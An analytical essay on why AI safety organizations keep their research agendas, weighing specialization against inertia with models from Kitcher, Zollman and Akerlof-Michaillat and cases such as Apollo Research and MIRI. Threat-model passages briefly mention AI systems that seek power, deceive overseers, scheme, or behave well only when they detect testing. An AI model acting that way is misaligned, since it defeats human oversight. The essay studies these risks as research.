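# Why AI safety organizations keep their research agendas: deliberate specialization or institutional inertia

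## The two explanations and how evidence could separate them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A handful of small nonprofits worked on the problem in the 2000s. The field now also includes teams at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, independent research organizations, university groups and government institutes. Many of these organizations formed around a particular view of how AI could go wrong, and quite a few still work from much the same view, although AI has changed a great deal since then.

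There are two common explanations for why an AI safety organization keeps its research agenda. The specialization explanation is that the agenda is the organization's best contribution to a field in which others cover other possibilities. The inertia explanation is that changing the agenda is difficult, and the organization would keep it even if the evidence turned against it. The difference matters to funders because pressing a useful specialist to switch to a more popular agenda could end work that nobody else does, while leaving an inert organization alone could mean paying for work that its own staff would not choose to begin today.

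### Threat models and research agendas

A threat model describes how AI could cause great harm, including which systems would be involved, what steps would lead to the harm, and why safeguards would fail. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, divides threat models into two parts in his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The development model describes how people develop powerful AI, and the risk model describes how that AI leads to catastrophe.

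Shah's examples show why both parts are needed. One old picture treats a future AI as a utility maximizer, a system that always picks the action with the highest score on some fixed measure of value. Such a system would have reason to seek power, resources and its own survival, and possible remedies are to build systems that optimize only mildly or that learn the right measure from human behavior. But the picture doesn't describe how anyone would come to build such a system, so Shah couldn't estimate how likely it was. Language models were a plausible route to powerful AI, but without an account of what would go wrong, there was no specific problem to fix. Shah's own threat model includes both parts. Neural networks learn general skills from many tasks, the world changes (a pandemic, say), and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. The remedies include interpretability,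 the study of what a network computes internally, and training that deliberately searches for such failures.

A research agenda is the set of problems and methods an organization works on over several years, and a threat model usually justifies it. For example, Apollo Research announced itself in London in May 2023. Its founders thought that deception, where a model looks aligned but hides that it is not, was a crucial step in many routes to catastrophe, and that detecting it was the most tractable way to intervene. So they set out to build behavioral tests for deception and to work on interpretability. Someone mainly worried about criminals misusing an obedient AI would have had little reason to start there.

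The link between an organization's threat model and its agenda is often looser than this. In 2022, safety researchers at DeepMind reviewed published threat models to help them choose projects. *Clarifying AI X-risk* describes their consensus model, in which developers scale up existing methods, a system with unintended goals seeks power, and people fail to catch it because it deceives them. They came to think that researchers agreed more about the sources of risk than their disputes suggested, but still disagreed about how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it. Two organizations can therefore share a threat model and still have quite different agendas. An organization can also work on only some of the risks it recognizes. Google DeepMind's later plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), names four areas of risk and concentrates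 its technical work on two, misuse and misalignment.

### What exactly stays the same

The claim that an organization never changes can refer to at least five things: its mission, threat model, research agenda, methods, and staff. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Over three years, Apollo Research's agenda changed more than the concern behind it. In January 2026 Apollo left its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. It gave its mission as reducing extreme risks from frontier AI systems. The *Apollo Update May 2026* still expressed worry about scheming, meaning AI systems that pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. But Apollo now put most weight on whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences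 will fail. It made tests of today's models its second priority because they cannot show what the next generation will do. It had also added a team that builds monitors for coding agents and has a product to sell.

Whether Apollo has changed depends on whether one looks at its threat models or its research agenda. Its threat models have stayed the same, but anyone tracking its agenda would probably record a pivot, meaning a deliberate change in the main line of work. Staff turnover complicates the matter further, because an organization's work can change as people join and leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

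Organization theorists ran into the same difficulty. Michael Hannan and John Freeman's theory of structural inertia, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, covered only an organization's core features, which they listed as mission, form of authority, basic technology and general marketing strategy. Researchers testing the theory went on to describe all sorts of features as core. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) called the restriction to core features unfounded and proposed looking instead at how much else has to change when one thing does. In its model, a change in one unit puts other units out of line with the new rules, and as those units adjust, they disturb still others. Meanwhile, the organization misses opportunities, loses resources and runs a higher risk of closing.

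Their model covers formal structure, not beliefs, but the analogy to research agendas is easy to draw. A safety organization can replace a testing technique in a month, while a new threat model could disrupt its agenda, hiring and case to donors all at once. We should therefore expect threat models to outlast methods even at an organization that responds well to evidence, so a ten-year-old threat model is weaker evidence of inertia than a ten-year-old method.

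### The case for specialization

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna gave a clear argument for why a field might want its members to keep their different agendas. She started from the fact that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Researchers who expect future systems to resemble current ones have reason to experiment on current ones, while others have reason to work from first principles. Researchers can also differ over whether to write safety rules explicitly or have systems learn them from data, and over whether to plan for one unified agent or many separate parts. Some of these assumptions will be wrong, so at least one team is more likely to be right if different teams make different assumptions.

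The worth of an agenda therefore depends on what other groups are doing. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then did highly theoretical work on a unified agent and has since changed course. She granted that its research was controversial but valued it because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. On this reasoning, a team can be right to keep its agenda even if it thinks a rival approach is more promising, because switching would add one more team to a popular approach and leave the unpopular one with none. The essay *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* adds a related worry, that people who come to the subject through the same few ideas are likely to make the same mistakes.

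Calls for new organizations fall into the same category. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued mainly that talent was being wasted. He guessed that between two and twenty times as many capable people wanted to work on AI safety as the existing organizations could take. He thought that if the field had to grow about tenfold every two years, it could not rely on those organizations alone. He also wanted it to spread its bets widely, because it is hard to predict who will turn out to matter. He wanted much of the growth to come early, partly so that researchers could build expertise and take on agendas that need a long time to produce results, which is itself an argument for sticking with an agenda. When a commenter, Ben West, suggested that would-be founders might do more good as managers at existing organizations, Hobbhahn replied that this hardly works for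 someone whose agenda no existing organization pursues.

Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo and acknowledged that the piece was biased. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) argued for more founders and for incubators that would produce new agendas, and declared a similar interest. A bigger gap in the argument is that more organizations need not mean more approaches. Hobbhahn thought a new group could reasonably spend its first year or so replicating other people's work.

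The strongest version of the specialization explanation is that good work on a hard problem takes years of accumulated skill, nobody can yet say which problem is the right one, and the field can found new organizations to pursue new ideas, so the old ones don't have to. The last premise can be checked, and in 2023 it looked doubtful. Ajeya Cotra, who handled technical safety grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Hobbhahn in a reply that she was the only person there focused mainly on such grants, and that the bar for funding someone to start an organization was higher than for funding the same person to do other things. If new organizations struggle to get started, the field depends more on old ones being able to change.

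### The case for inertia

John Wentworth (2024), himself an alignment researcher, gives a much bleaker account in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares most AI safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks they work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

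His first explanation is selection. In his example, a newcomer named Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking it. Another newcomer, Bob, spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Alice learns why her problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into technical governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going, and funders keep funding him. Anyone can see that he produces something, though nobody can easily measure whether it helps humanity survive. When this happens across a field, most of the people in it end up on easy problems, whether or not those problems are worth solving.

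Bob continues because he never receives a signal to stop, not because he is stubborn. This makes the story a stronger case for inertia than one about closed-minded people would be. The person who received bad news responded to it and left the agenda, so the only people still working on it are those who never received any.

Wentworth's version for AI companies is harsher. In it, a chief executive wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker believes alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while another holds a view that, read loosely, allows it. The executive adopts the second view, and the version that finally spreads through the company is even friendlier to racing. Here the threat model comes after the plan, the reverse of the order in Apollo's announcement. If a company got its threat model this way, evidence against the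 threat model will do little to change the plan, because the plan was never based on it.

In his account, individual researchers also flinch from hard problems. A researcher who glimpses the hardest part of a problem and sees no way to start on it turns within seconds to something easier, and justifies the switch afterwards. If someone talks her out of that justification, she will find another.

Organizations add pressures of their own. Hannan and colleagues distinguish structural causes of delay from institutional ones (identity, and a sense that the existing arrangement is morally right), political ones (whose interests a change would hurt) and those that come from how organizations learn. All of these could plausibly occur in a small nonprofit with a famous founder. Replacing the staff might not help. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), in which Adam Shimi introduced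 a research incubator, points out that almost all programs for new conceptual researchers rely on mentors who already have an approach. Newcomers absorb the mentor's view of the problem and then find it hard to explore a very different one. An agenda can survive in this way for a decade without anyone deciding to ignore the evidence.

Wentworth's essay establishes less than its confident tone suggests. He mostly assumes that the field is looking in the wrong place, and he says openly that he is speculating about what goes on in other people's heads. He also concedes that the selection process he describes would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. A later reviewer of the essay thought that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability.

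Leo Gao, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that work that looks superficial may be a first step. He gave the example of neural networks, which language experts long dismissed as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real understanding, a position that became harder and harder to defend. Wentworth answered that he was complaining that poor work spreads best, not that there is a lot of it, since every field has poor work. Gao replied that in AI, too, the most popular work was for a long time not the work that mattered, and that hardly anyone noticed an early paper on scaling laws, which later proved central. Wentworth eventually agreed that interpretability suffers less from these pressures, and that it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as seems to remain. If the pressures differ that much between agendas, a single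 verdict on the whole field is too coarse, and any test for inertia has to examine each agenda separately.

### When both are true

Deliberate specialization and institutional inertia are competing explanations for why an organization keeps its research agenda. That question is separate from whether the field has a good portfolio, meaning a sensible spread of people and money across different approaches. The field can have a good portfolio even if every organization in it is inert.

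Suppose six founders with different threat models start six organizations, and none of the organizations ever changes its mind. The field would cover six possibilities and look from outside like a planned division of labor, even though inertia explains each organization's agenda. A funder might even prefer this. Krakovna urged grantmakers to keep diversifying the field, and a grantmaker who wants an unusual assumption covered for ten years might reasonably fund people who will never abandon it. The specialization would then be deliberate on the funder's part but accidental on the grantee's. Similarly, Krakovna valued MIRI's assumptions because they were rare, but that is no evidence that MIRI held them for that reason.

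A portfolio of this kind works until researchers need to move. If evidence rules out one of the six threat models, the people working on it stay, and if a seventh turns up, nobody moves to cover it. Careful specialists can also leave gaps, since they may misjudge what others are doing. DeepMind's review found an apparent gap, as none of the published threat models it covered combined catastrophe from many interacting systems with goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new circumstances but pursues the wrong goal.

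The two camps even recommend similar remedies. Wentworth wants to recruit people with the technical skill of a physics postdoc and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, which would add an independent bet.

The two explanations imply different responses to a change in circumstances. A specialist has reason to reconsider its agenda when the evidence turns against it, or when a second organization starts doing the same work well. An inert organization carries on in both cases. Showing that a change of agenda would take substantial resources does not separate the explanations, because this is true for specialists too, and a sensible one will tolerate some bad news before making the change.

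### How much an observation should count

A likelihood ratio makes this comparison exact. It is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if specialization) ÷ P(observation if inertia)

An observer's odds after the observation should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method. In each row, the observer starts at odds of 1 to 1.

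| Observation | If specialization | If inertia | Ratio | New odds, specialization to inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its agenda for five years | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 8 to 9 |
| Leaves its agenda within five years | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Drops a project that missed its stated milestone | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 to 1 |
| Continues the project after the missed milestone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 5 to 9 |

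Five years of persistence lowers the probability of specialization only from 50 percent to about 47, because both kinds of organization usually stay put. Dropping the failed project raises it to about 83 percent. On these numbers, it would take fourteen long-lived agendas to bring the odds to 5 to 1 in favor of inertia, assuming that one explanation fits all fourteen organizations and that each is an independent observation. The observations are not independent when organizations share funders and train one another's staff.

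The figure for a specialist is no higher than 0.5 because a specialist working on a long shot expects setbacks, and may be right to try again if nobody else is working on the same problem. Continuing after a missed milestone is therefore only modest evidence of inertia.

The 0.1 matters more, because an inert organization can easily drop a small side project that nobody there cares about. If the chance of that is 0.4, the ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and the observation is only slightly stronger evidence than persistence was. The response to bad news is strong evidence only if the project matters to the organization and the organization named the milestone beforehand, since a milestone chosen afterwards can fit whatever happened. The news also has to bear on the layer of the agenda in question. Dropping a failed technique shows that an organization will revise its methods, but not whether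 it would revise its threat model.

Apollo gave an evidential reason for changing its agenda, which was that tests of current models cannot reveal what later models will do. But its update mentions no missed milestone, and Apollo was growing at the time, so giving its tests lower priority probably required little sacrifice. The change is better evidence of responsiveness than three more years of the same tests would have been, but it is far too weak to justify a ratio of 5.

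## Formal models of useful and harmful persistence

An observer needs to know how specialized and inert organizations would each behave when the evidence changes in order to tell them apart. Philosophers, economists and sociologists have built models of research communities and organizations that help predict this behavior. In some models, people who stick with an unpopular approach make the whole field more likely to succeed. In others, approaches and organizations survive for reasons unrelated to merit. None of these models is about AI safety, so their usefulness here depends largely on how well their assumptions fit the field.

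### How many people should work on the weaker approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked what would happen if every scientist in a field followed the evidence perfectly. His example was the dispute between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favors phlogiston by 51 to 49 on a morning in 1787, and an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If all chemists adopt the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to the new chemistry once they hear the result. Kitcher thought this was bad for the field, because when the evidence is so close, somebody should be working on each theory. For the same reason, he was glad that a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists' arguments seemed to show that no force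 could move the continents.

To find out how many people should work on each option, Kitcher imagined chemists trying to discover the structure of a molecule by one of two methods. Each method has a return function, which gives its chance of success when n people work on it. One of the functions he considered is

p(n) = c(1 − e^(−kn))

Here c is the ceiling, the chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly adding researchers brings the method close to it. The first few researchers add a lot, and later ones add less and less.

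Suppose a field has 20 researchers and two approaches, A and B. A has a ceiling of 0.6, B has a ceiling of 0.3, k is 0.2 for both, and whether one succeeds is independent of whether the other does. If n people work on A, then

P(A succeeds) = 0.6(1 − e^(−0.2n))

P(B succeeds) = 0.3(1 − e^(−0.2(20 − n)))

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P(A succeeds)) × (1 − P(B succeeds))

Method A is twice as likely to succeed as method B with the same number of researchers, so a researcher who just wants to use the better method will choose A. If all 20 researchers do that, the field's chance of success is only about 0.59. The twentieth researcher on A adds about 0.002 to A's chance, while one researcher on B would give B a chance of about 0.05. The best split is 13 on A and 7 on B, which raises the field's chance to about 0.66.

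Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number of researchers for A is then (kN + ln c₁ − ln c₂)/2k, where N is the total number of researchers and c₁ and c₂ are the two ceilings. In this example, that is about 12. If the methods instead succeed independently, the best number for A is one higher, because some of B's successes come when A has also succeeded and so add nothing. Under Kitcher's assumption, the field should divide its effort whenever ln c₁ − ln c₂ is less than kN. Here the left side is about 0.7 and the right side is 4, so the condition is easily met.

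Suppose new evidence cuts B's ceiling from 0.3 to 0.05. The best split becomes 18 people on A and 2 on B, so five of the seven people on B should move to A.

| Researchers on A and B | Field's chance of success before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| 18 and 2 | 0.625 | 0.590 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.652 | 0.584 |
| 13 and 7 | 0.656 | 0.572 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.644 | 0.540 |

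If nobody switches agendas, the field has a lower chance of success (0.572) than if it had never diversified (0.589). So even a portfolio that was well chosen at the start has to change as evidence comes in.

Researchers lose some effectiveness when they move to a new agenda, and studies in other sciences have measured this loss. In this example, the loss would have to be very large to justify staying, because the field breaks even if the five people who move together do the work of about 1.2 experienced researchers on A. However, the total gain from moving is less than two percentage points, which everyone involved could easily overlook. Two people should stay on B even after the bad news, so one team that stays may be doing what the field needs, but it would be hard to justify all seven people staying.

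### Getting people to spread out

Some researchers need to choose B, but those who only want to use the best method never will. Kitcher suggested that ambition could solve this problem. Suppose whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A researcher's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all 20 on A, each has about a 3 percent chance, while anyone who moved to B alone would have about a 5 percent chance. So people move to B until nobody gains by moving. If we ignore who gets the prize when both methods succeed, they stop with 15 on A and 5 on B. The field's chance of success is then 0.652, almost as high as with the best split.

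These prize-seekers also respond to evidence. When B's ceiling falls to 0.05, someone working on B alone has less than a 1 percent chance of the prize, compared with 3 percent on A. Everybody leaves B, including the two people who should have stayed, but this overreaction does the field little harm.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain a rule that can look unfair, under which the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and rivals who were about to make it get little or nothing. Strevens argued that rewards in science serve to allocate effort among research programs so that society benefits as much as possible. Rewarding only the winner works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. A researcher who joins a crowded program will probably have to share the credit, so a less promising program with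 fewer people can be the better choice.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objected that this defense assumes published findings will replicate. The priority rule gives researchers little reason to check whether they do. This is a problem for a portfolio of research approaches, because researchers need reliable results to know when to switch.

Under the return function above, the first person on an approach gets the biggest reward, but some research needs several people before it makes much progress. Kitcher modeled this with an S-shaped curve, on which progress is slow until a critical mass has gathered. Suppose A and B keep their original ceilings, and each needs eight people to reach its ceiling on such a curve. If all 20 researchers start on A, someone who leaves alone for B cuts her chance of the prize from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, so nobody leaves. If three leave together,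 each has a chance of 3.2 percent. A field can therefore stay on one approach even though every researcher would switch if it improved her chances. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. An AI safety organization could do the same for its field if its leaders are willing to change approach.

### When both approaches rest on one assumption

The benefit of splitting the researchers depends on A and B failing for different reasons. Suppose both are ways to detect whether an AI system is deceiving its developers, and both are useful only if the developers act on a warning. If there is a 70 percent chance that they will, and the figures above hold only when they do, the 13 to 7 split gives an overall chance of 0.46 instead of 0.66. If developers ignore warnings, the chance is zero however the researchers are split between A and B.

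A weak third approach could be worth having if it works even when developers ignore warnings. If its ceiling is 0.2 and its k is the same, moving three people to it from A and two from B raises the field's overall chance of success from 0.46 to 0.50. Where developers ignore warnings, the chance rises from zero to about 13 percent.

Counting agendas can make a field look more diverse than it is, because agendas with different methods may share assumptions. Krakovna compares agendas by what each assumes about future AI, which is more informative than comparing their methods. Shared assumptions also matter for judging persistence. Two organizations may each sincerely say they keep their agenda because the other covers the alternative. If evidence then counts against an assumption they share, both have reason to change, and neither can use the other's work to justify staying.

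### Stubborn researchers can protect a field from early mistakes

Researchers in Kitcher's model know each method's chances of success, but in models that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010, they have to learn those chances by trying the methods. Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers. Bacteriologists had suggested a bacterial cause as early as 1875. But in 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria could live in the human stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers dropped the idea and worked on stomach acid, so very few people were looking for the bacteria that would have proved Palmer wrong. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall eventually won a Nobel Prize for showing that they cause most ulcers.

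In Zollman's 2010 model, each researcher chooses between two methods with success rates of 0.500 and 0.499. In each round, she runs 1,000 trials of the method she currently thinks is better. She shares the results with the colleagues she is connected to, and everyone who sees them updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule. An unlucky run with the better method can persuade everyone to abandon it, and they then get no more data on it that could change their minds.

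Zollman found two ways to prevent this, one of which is to limit communication. If researchers in a circle see only their two neighbors' results, an unlucky run can't mislead everyone at once, and somebody probably keeps using the better method. The circle reached the right answer more often than a network in which everyone saw all the results, but it took longer.

The other way is stubbornness, which we can represent as the number of imaginary past trials behind a researcher's initial belief. Suppose two researchers both start by believing that a method works half the time, one based on 2 imaginary trials and the other on 7,000. They then see an unlucky batch of 470 successes in 1,000. The first researcher's estimate falls from 0.500 to 0.470, while the stubborn one's falls only to about 0.496. When researchers were this stubborn, the fully connected network became the most reliable. Combining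 great stubbornness with poor communication worked badly, because the researchers often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that diversity should be transient, lasting only long enough to prevent an early mistake.

An outside observer couldn't tell a stubborn researcher in this model from an inert one for a long time. But the stubborn researcher counts every result, and enough contrary results will change her mind. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino et al., 2024) includes "behavioral inertia" among the factors that help groups by temporarily preserving different solutions. So inertia can help a field, as long as researchers change course once the evidence is clear.

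Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how much Zollman's results depended on his choice of parameters. They ran at least 10,000 simulations of his 2007 model for each setting and compared the circle with the fully connected network. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the two networks differed by less than two percentage points in how often researchers found the better method when the success rates were 0.50 and 0.51, and did not differ when the better method's rate was 0.525 or higher. With 100 researchers and rates of 0.500 and 0.501, researchers found the better method in 99.12 percent of runs in the connected network and in all runs in the circle, but they took an average of 20 rounds in the connected network and 1,977 in the circle.

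Poor communication therefore helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data per round or very similar options. Pöyhönen (2017) found something similar with a different kind of model, in which scientists search for good solutions. Variety in their search strategies helped only when the problems were difficult enough. Rosenstock and colleagues also pointed out that hiding some of the data is an odd response to a shortage of good data. A field can get the same protection that poor communication gives, while everyone still sees all the results, if researchers are stubborn or keep exploring options that look worse, or if the field requires a certain amount of data before it drops a theory.

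Rosenstock and colleagues did not reject Zollman's broader point. In every model they discussed, a field did better if it kept a range of beliefs for a time. This gives some support for tolerating stubborn organizations, but much less for the idea that safety organizations should keep away from one another's results. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants try to win everyone else over regardless of the evidence, and well-connected networks did better. That result may be more relevant to a field where some researchers work for companies with a product to sell.

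### Selection for reliable organizations

Hannan and Freeman's 1984 paper on structural inertia explains persistence without reference to whether an organization is right. Clients, donors and regulators prefer organizations that do what they promised and can account for how they did it. To be reliable, an organization has to do much the same thing tomorrow as it did today, which requires fixed goals and standard routines. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account of the theory, these goals and routines make an organization's structure reproducible but also hard to change. Inert organizations attempt fewer changes to their core features, and each attempt raises the risk of failure. Reliable organizations therefore tend both to survive and to be inert.

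Selection can make a group of organizations more inert over time even if no single organization becomes more rigid. Suppose 100 organizations start in the same year, half of them inert and half flexible. Each year 5 percent of the inert ones close, compared with 12 percent of the flexible ones, because reorganizing disrupts their work and worries their donors. After ten years about 30 inert organizations and 14 flexible ones remain, so the inert share has risen from 50 to 68 percent. Someone who studied only the survivors might conclude that organizations become more rigid with age, or even that rigidity is good for research.

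On this theory, individual organizations seldom adapt, so a field changes mainly because new organizations start and old ones close. The theory allows for some change inside organizations, and Kelly and Amburgey report that later researchers in the same tradition came to treat it as being as important as foundings and failures. The theory is also compatible with good research, because a donor may value reliability for the sake of a ten-year project that needs it. But the same process would also keep an organization alive if its project were useless, as long as it delivered its annual reports on time.

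### How a false paradigm survives

In Hannan and Freeman's theory, organizations survive because they are reliable. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, showed how a body of ideas can survive because of who decides on promotions. Their model has two paradigms, Better and Worse. Better describes the world more accurately, but nobody knows that. Senior scientists train juniors, who adopt their adviser's paradigm and keep it for life. Some juniors then win promotion to senior positions, and the rest leave the field.

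Without bias, promotion depends only on the quality of a junior's research. Better juniors do better work on average, though luck and skill matter too. The power of a science is the chance that an unbiased evaluator would turn down a Worse junior. Suppose unbiased evaluators would promote 60 percent of Better juniors and 50 percent of Worse ones, so that power is 0.5. The Better paradigm would then spread every year and eventually prevail, as economists such as Milton Friedman expected, and weak evidence would slow its spread but not stop it.

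Adding a mild preference for like-minded people to the model changes an evaluator's chance of turning down a Better junior, and of promoting a Worse one, by a fraction ε. The promotion rates below use an ε of 0.2.

| Evaluator | Promotes a Better junior | Promotes a Worse junior |
|---|---|---|
| Better senior | 68% | 40% |
| Worse senior | 52% | 60% |

Both camps are equally biased. But suppose that only 10 percent of the seniors belong to the Better camp and that the field picks evaluators at random, so that any junior faces a Worse senior nine times out of ten. A Better junior's chance of promotion is then 0.1 × 68 + 0.9 × 52, or 53.6 percent, and a Worse junior's is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60, or 58 percent. The Worse camp has the advantage even though its research is poorer. Its juniors become seniors, who train more juniors and evaluate other people's, and this further lowers the chances of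 each new generation of Better juniors until the Better paradigm disappears.

The outcome depends on how many Better seniors there are at the start. Write α for the chance that an unbiased evaluator turns down a Better junior (0.4 here) and β for the chance that one promotes a Worse junior (0.5). The tipping point for the Better camp's share of senior positions is

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) ÷ ((α + β) × ε)]

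which comes to about 22 percent. If the Better camp starts above this share, it wins, and if it starts below, it loses. There is no tipping point at all if power, 1 − β, is at least α + ε/(1 + ε). The right side of this condition is about 0.57 in the example, so the assumed power of 0.5 is too low. Raising it to 0.6 would let the Better paradigm win from any starting share above zero.

Akerlof and Michaillat stress better tests as the way out for a field that is already stuck, but their condition also implies that reducing the bias can be enough. If ε falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example, power of 0.5 is sufficient and the tipping point disappears. Their historical cases include the slow acceptance that the Earth moves around the Sun and the long survival of bloodletting. They compare the process to an experiment with flour beetles. The beetles ate the eggs of their own species but were more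 inclined to eat another's, and the species that did better alone didn't always survive the competition. *Beetles*, an earlier version of the work, applied the idea to hierarchical organizations, where the same bias can fill the top positions with people who are wrong.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a related process that can occur without favoritism. Laboratories compete for jobs and prestige by publishing, and the most successful ones train more people, who copy their methods. Careful work takes longer, so careful laboratories publish less and train fewer successors. This resembles Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob, in which the person who picks the easy problem gets results and stays in the field.

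### Which assumptions fit AI safety

AI safety researchers may not recognize a correct answer as readily as Kitcher's chemists do, because the catastrophe they are trying to prevent has not occurred. When Kitcher turned from methods to theories, he also assumed that any theory that overcomes all its known problems is true, which he called very optimistic. That assumption would be dangerous in AI safety, because a method could pass every test on current AI systems and then fail on a more capable system, or on one that behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested. AI safety organizations will rarely get evidence as clear as a fall in B's ceiling from 0.3 to 0.05.

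Researchers can still test parts of a threat model, such as whether current systems deceive people or whether a certain tool detects deception. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, the field probably has fairly high power to reject a bad tool and low power to reject a bad threat model, so their mechanism more plausibly explains long-lived threat models than long-lived methods. But responsive organizations also change threat models less often than methods, so we can't tell whether their mechanism or responsiveness is the right explanation just from seeing threat models outlast methods.

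The models of credit fit AI safety only loosely. Nobody can award a prize for preventing a catastrophe until it is clear that the method worked, which is too late to guide anyone's choice of approach. Safety researchers get jobs, grants and reputation much earlier, for work that seems promising to employers, funders and peers. If funders pay extra for neglected approaches, as Krakovna urged them to, researchers will spread out much as Kitcher's prize-seekers do. But the same ambition will push researchers toward a single approach if funders prefer those that many respected people already support.

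Zollman's result is perhaps more relevant to AI safety than to many larger sciences, because only a few groups work on each question, clear results are scarce, and rival approaches are difficult to compare. Rosenstock and colleagues still found a benefit from slow agreement under roughly these conditions. The field doesn't have much of the isolation that Zollman studied, since many of its organizations share funders and train one another's staff, so if something is preserving its diversity, it is more likely to be stubbornness. But the simulations run until the researchers agree or the rounds run out, and AI safety may not have that long. A field with ten years to find an answer might reasonably accept a higher risk of settling on the wrong approach if the alternative is to settle too late.

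AI safety mostly lacks tenure, but senior people still decide on fellowships, hiring and grants. The assumption that juniors adopt the views of whoever trains them matches Conjecture's complaint about mentors. The assumption that nobody changes their mind afterwards is too strong, because MIRI has changed course since Krakovna wrote about it, and Apollo has changed its agenda.

The most doubtful assumption is that evaluators come at random from the whole field. Organizations largely choose their own staff. If each camp in the example evaluated only its own juniors, Better juniors would have a 68 percent chance of promotion and Worse juniors 60 percent, whatever the size of the two camps. The Better paradigm's share of the field would then grow, even from a very small start. Separate organizations, including those that departing staff set up, can therefore protect a minority view that a single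 large institution would have eliminated. This protection is weaker if all the organizations depend on the same few grantmakers, who then take the role of the biased evaluator. Separation also does nothing to persuade people in the Worse camp, who can keep hiring one another as long as they have funding.

Hannan and Freeman's argument seems to fit independent nonprofits best. A nonprofit that lives on renewable grants has to show donors that it did what it proposed, and a sudden change of agenda makes this awkward. A large AI company, by contrast, depends on its products to survive, so it can reorganize or close its safety team without much risk to itself. An agenda that lasts ten years in such a team needs another explanation.

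### Where the predictions differ

Both families of models predict long-lived agendas and allow for a wide range of approaches at any one time, so neither observation can have a likelihood ratio far from 1. An organization's age doesn't help much either, because Hannan and Freeman would expect old organizations to change less often, and so would anyone who thinks specialists build up valuable skills.

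The predictions differ mostly about what happens after something changes.

| Event | If persistence serves the field | If persistence is unrelated to merit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lowers an approach's prospects | Most of its researchers move and a few stay | Its researchers stay, and its share falls only as people retire, organizations close or new people join other approaches |
| A second group starts doing the same work well | The approach becomes less attractive, and someone leaves for a neglected one | The approach becomes safer to work on because it has more senior supporters |
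| Evidence undermines an assumption that several agendas share | All of them come under review at about the same time | Each organization carries on, or changes only when its own money or staff change |
| Bad results accumulate slowly | Confidence falls gradually, and a stubborn group eventually moves | Confidence among existing staff has little connection with the results |
| Better tests become available | Existing researchers switch first | New recruits and new organizations switch first |
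| A capable junior disagrees with the senior staff | She has a fair chance of a job, especially if her approach is neglected | She has a worse chance than an equally good junior who agrees |

The arrival of a second group working on the same approach is an especially useful test because the two families of models make opposite predictions about it. In Kitcher's model, each additional person on an approach gives prize-seeking researchers a reason to choose another, while in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, each additional senior supporter of a view improves the prospects of everyone who shares it. The test also doesn't require knowing which approach is correct, which is an advantage in a field where the feared event hasn't happened.

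Evidence against an approach is harder to use, partly because people disagree about how bad the news is and partly because growth can hide whether researchers responded to it. In the 20-person example, the share of researchers on B should fall from 35 percent to 10 percent after the bad news. That happens if five of the seven people on B move to A, but also if all seven stay and 50 new people join A. Counts of papers or staff by topic could show the same decline in both cases, so a study has to follow particular people and organizations to see whether any moved.

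## Studies of scientists who change or keep their subject

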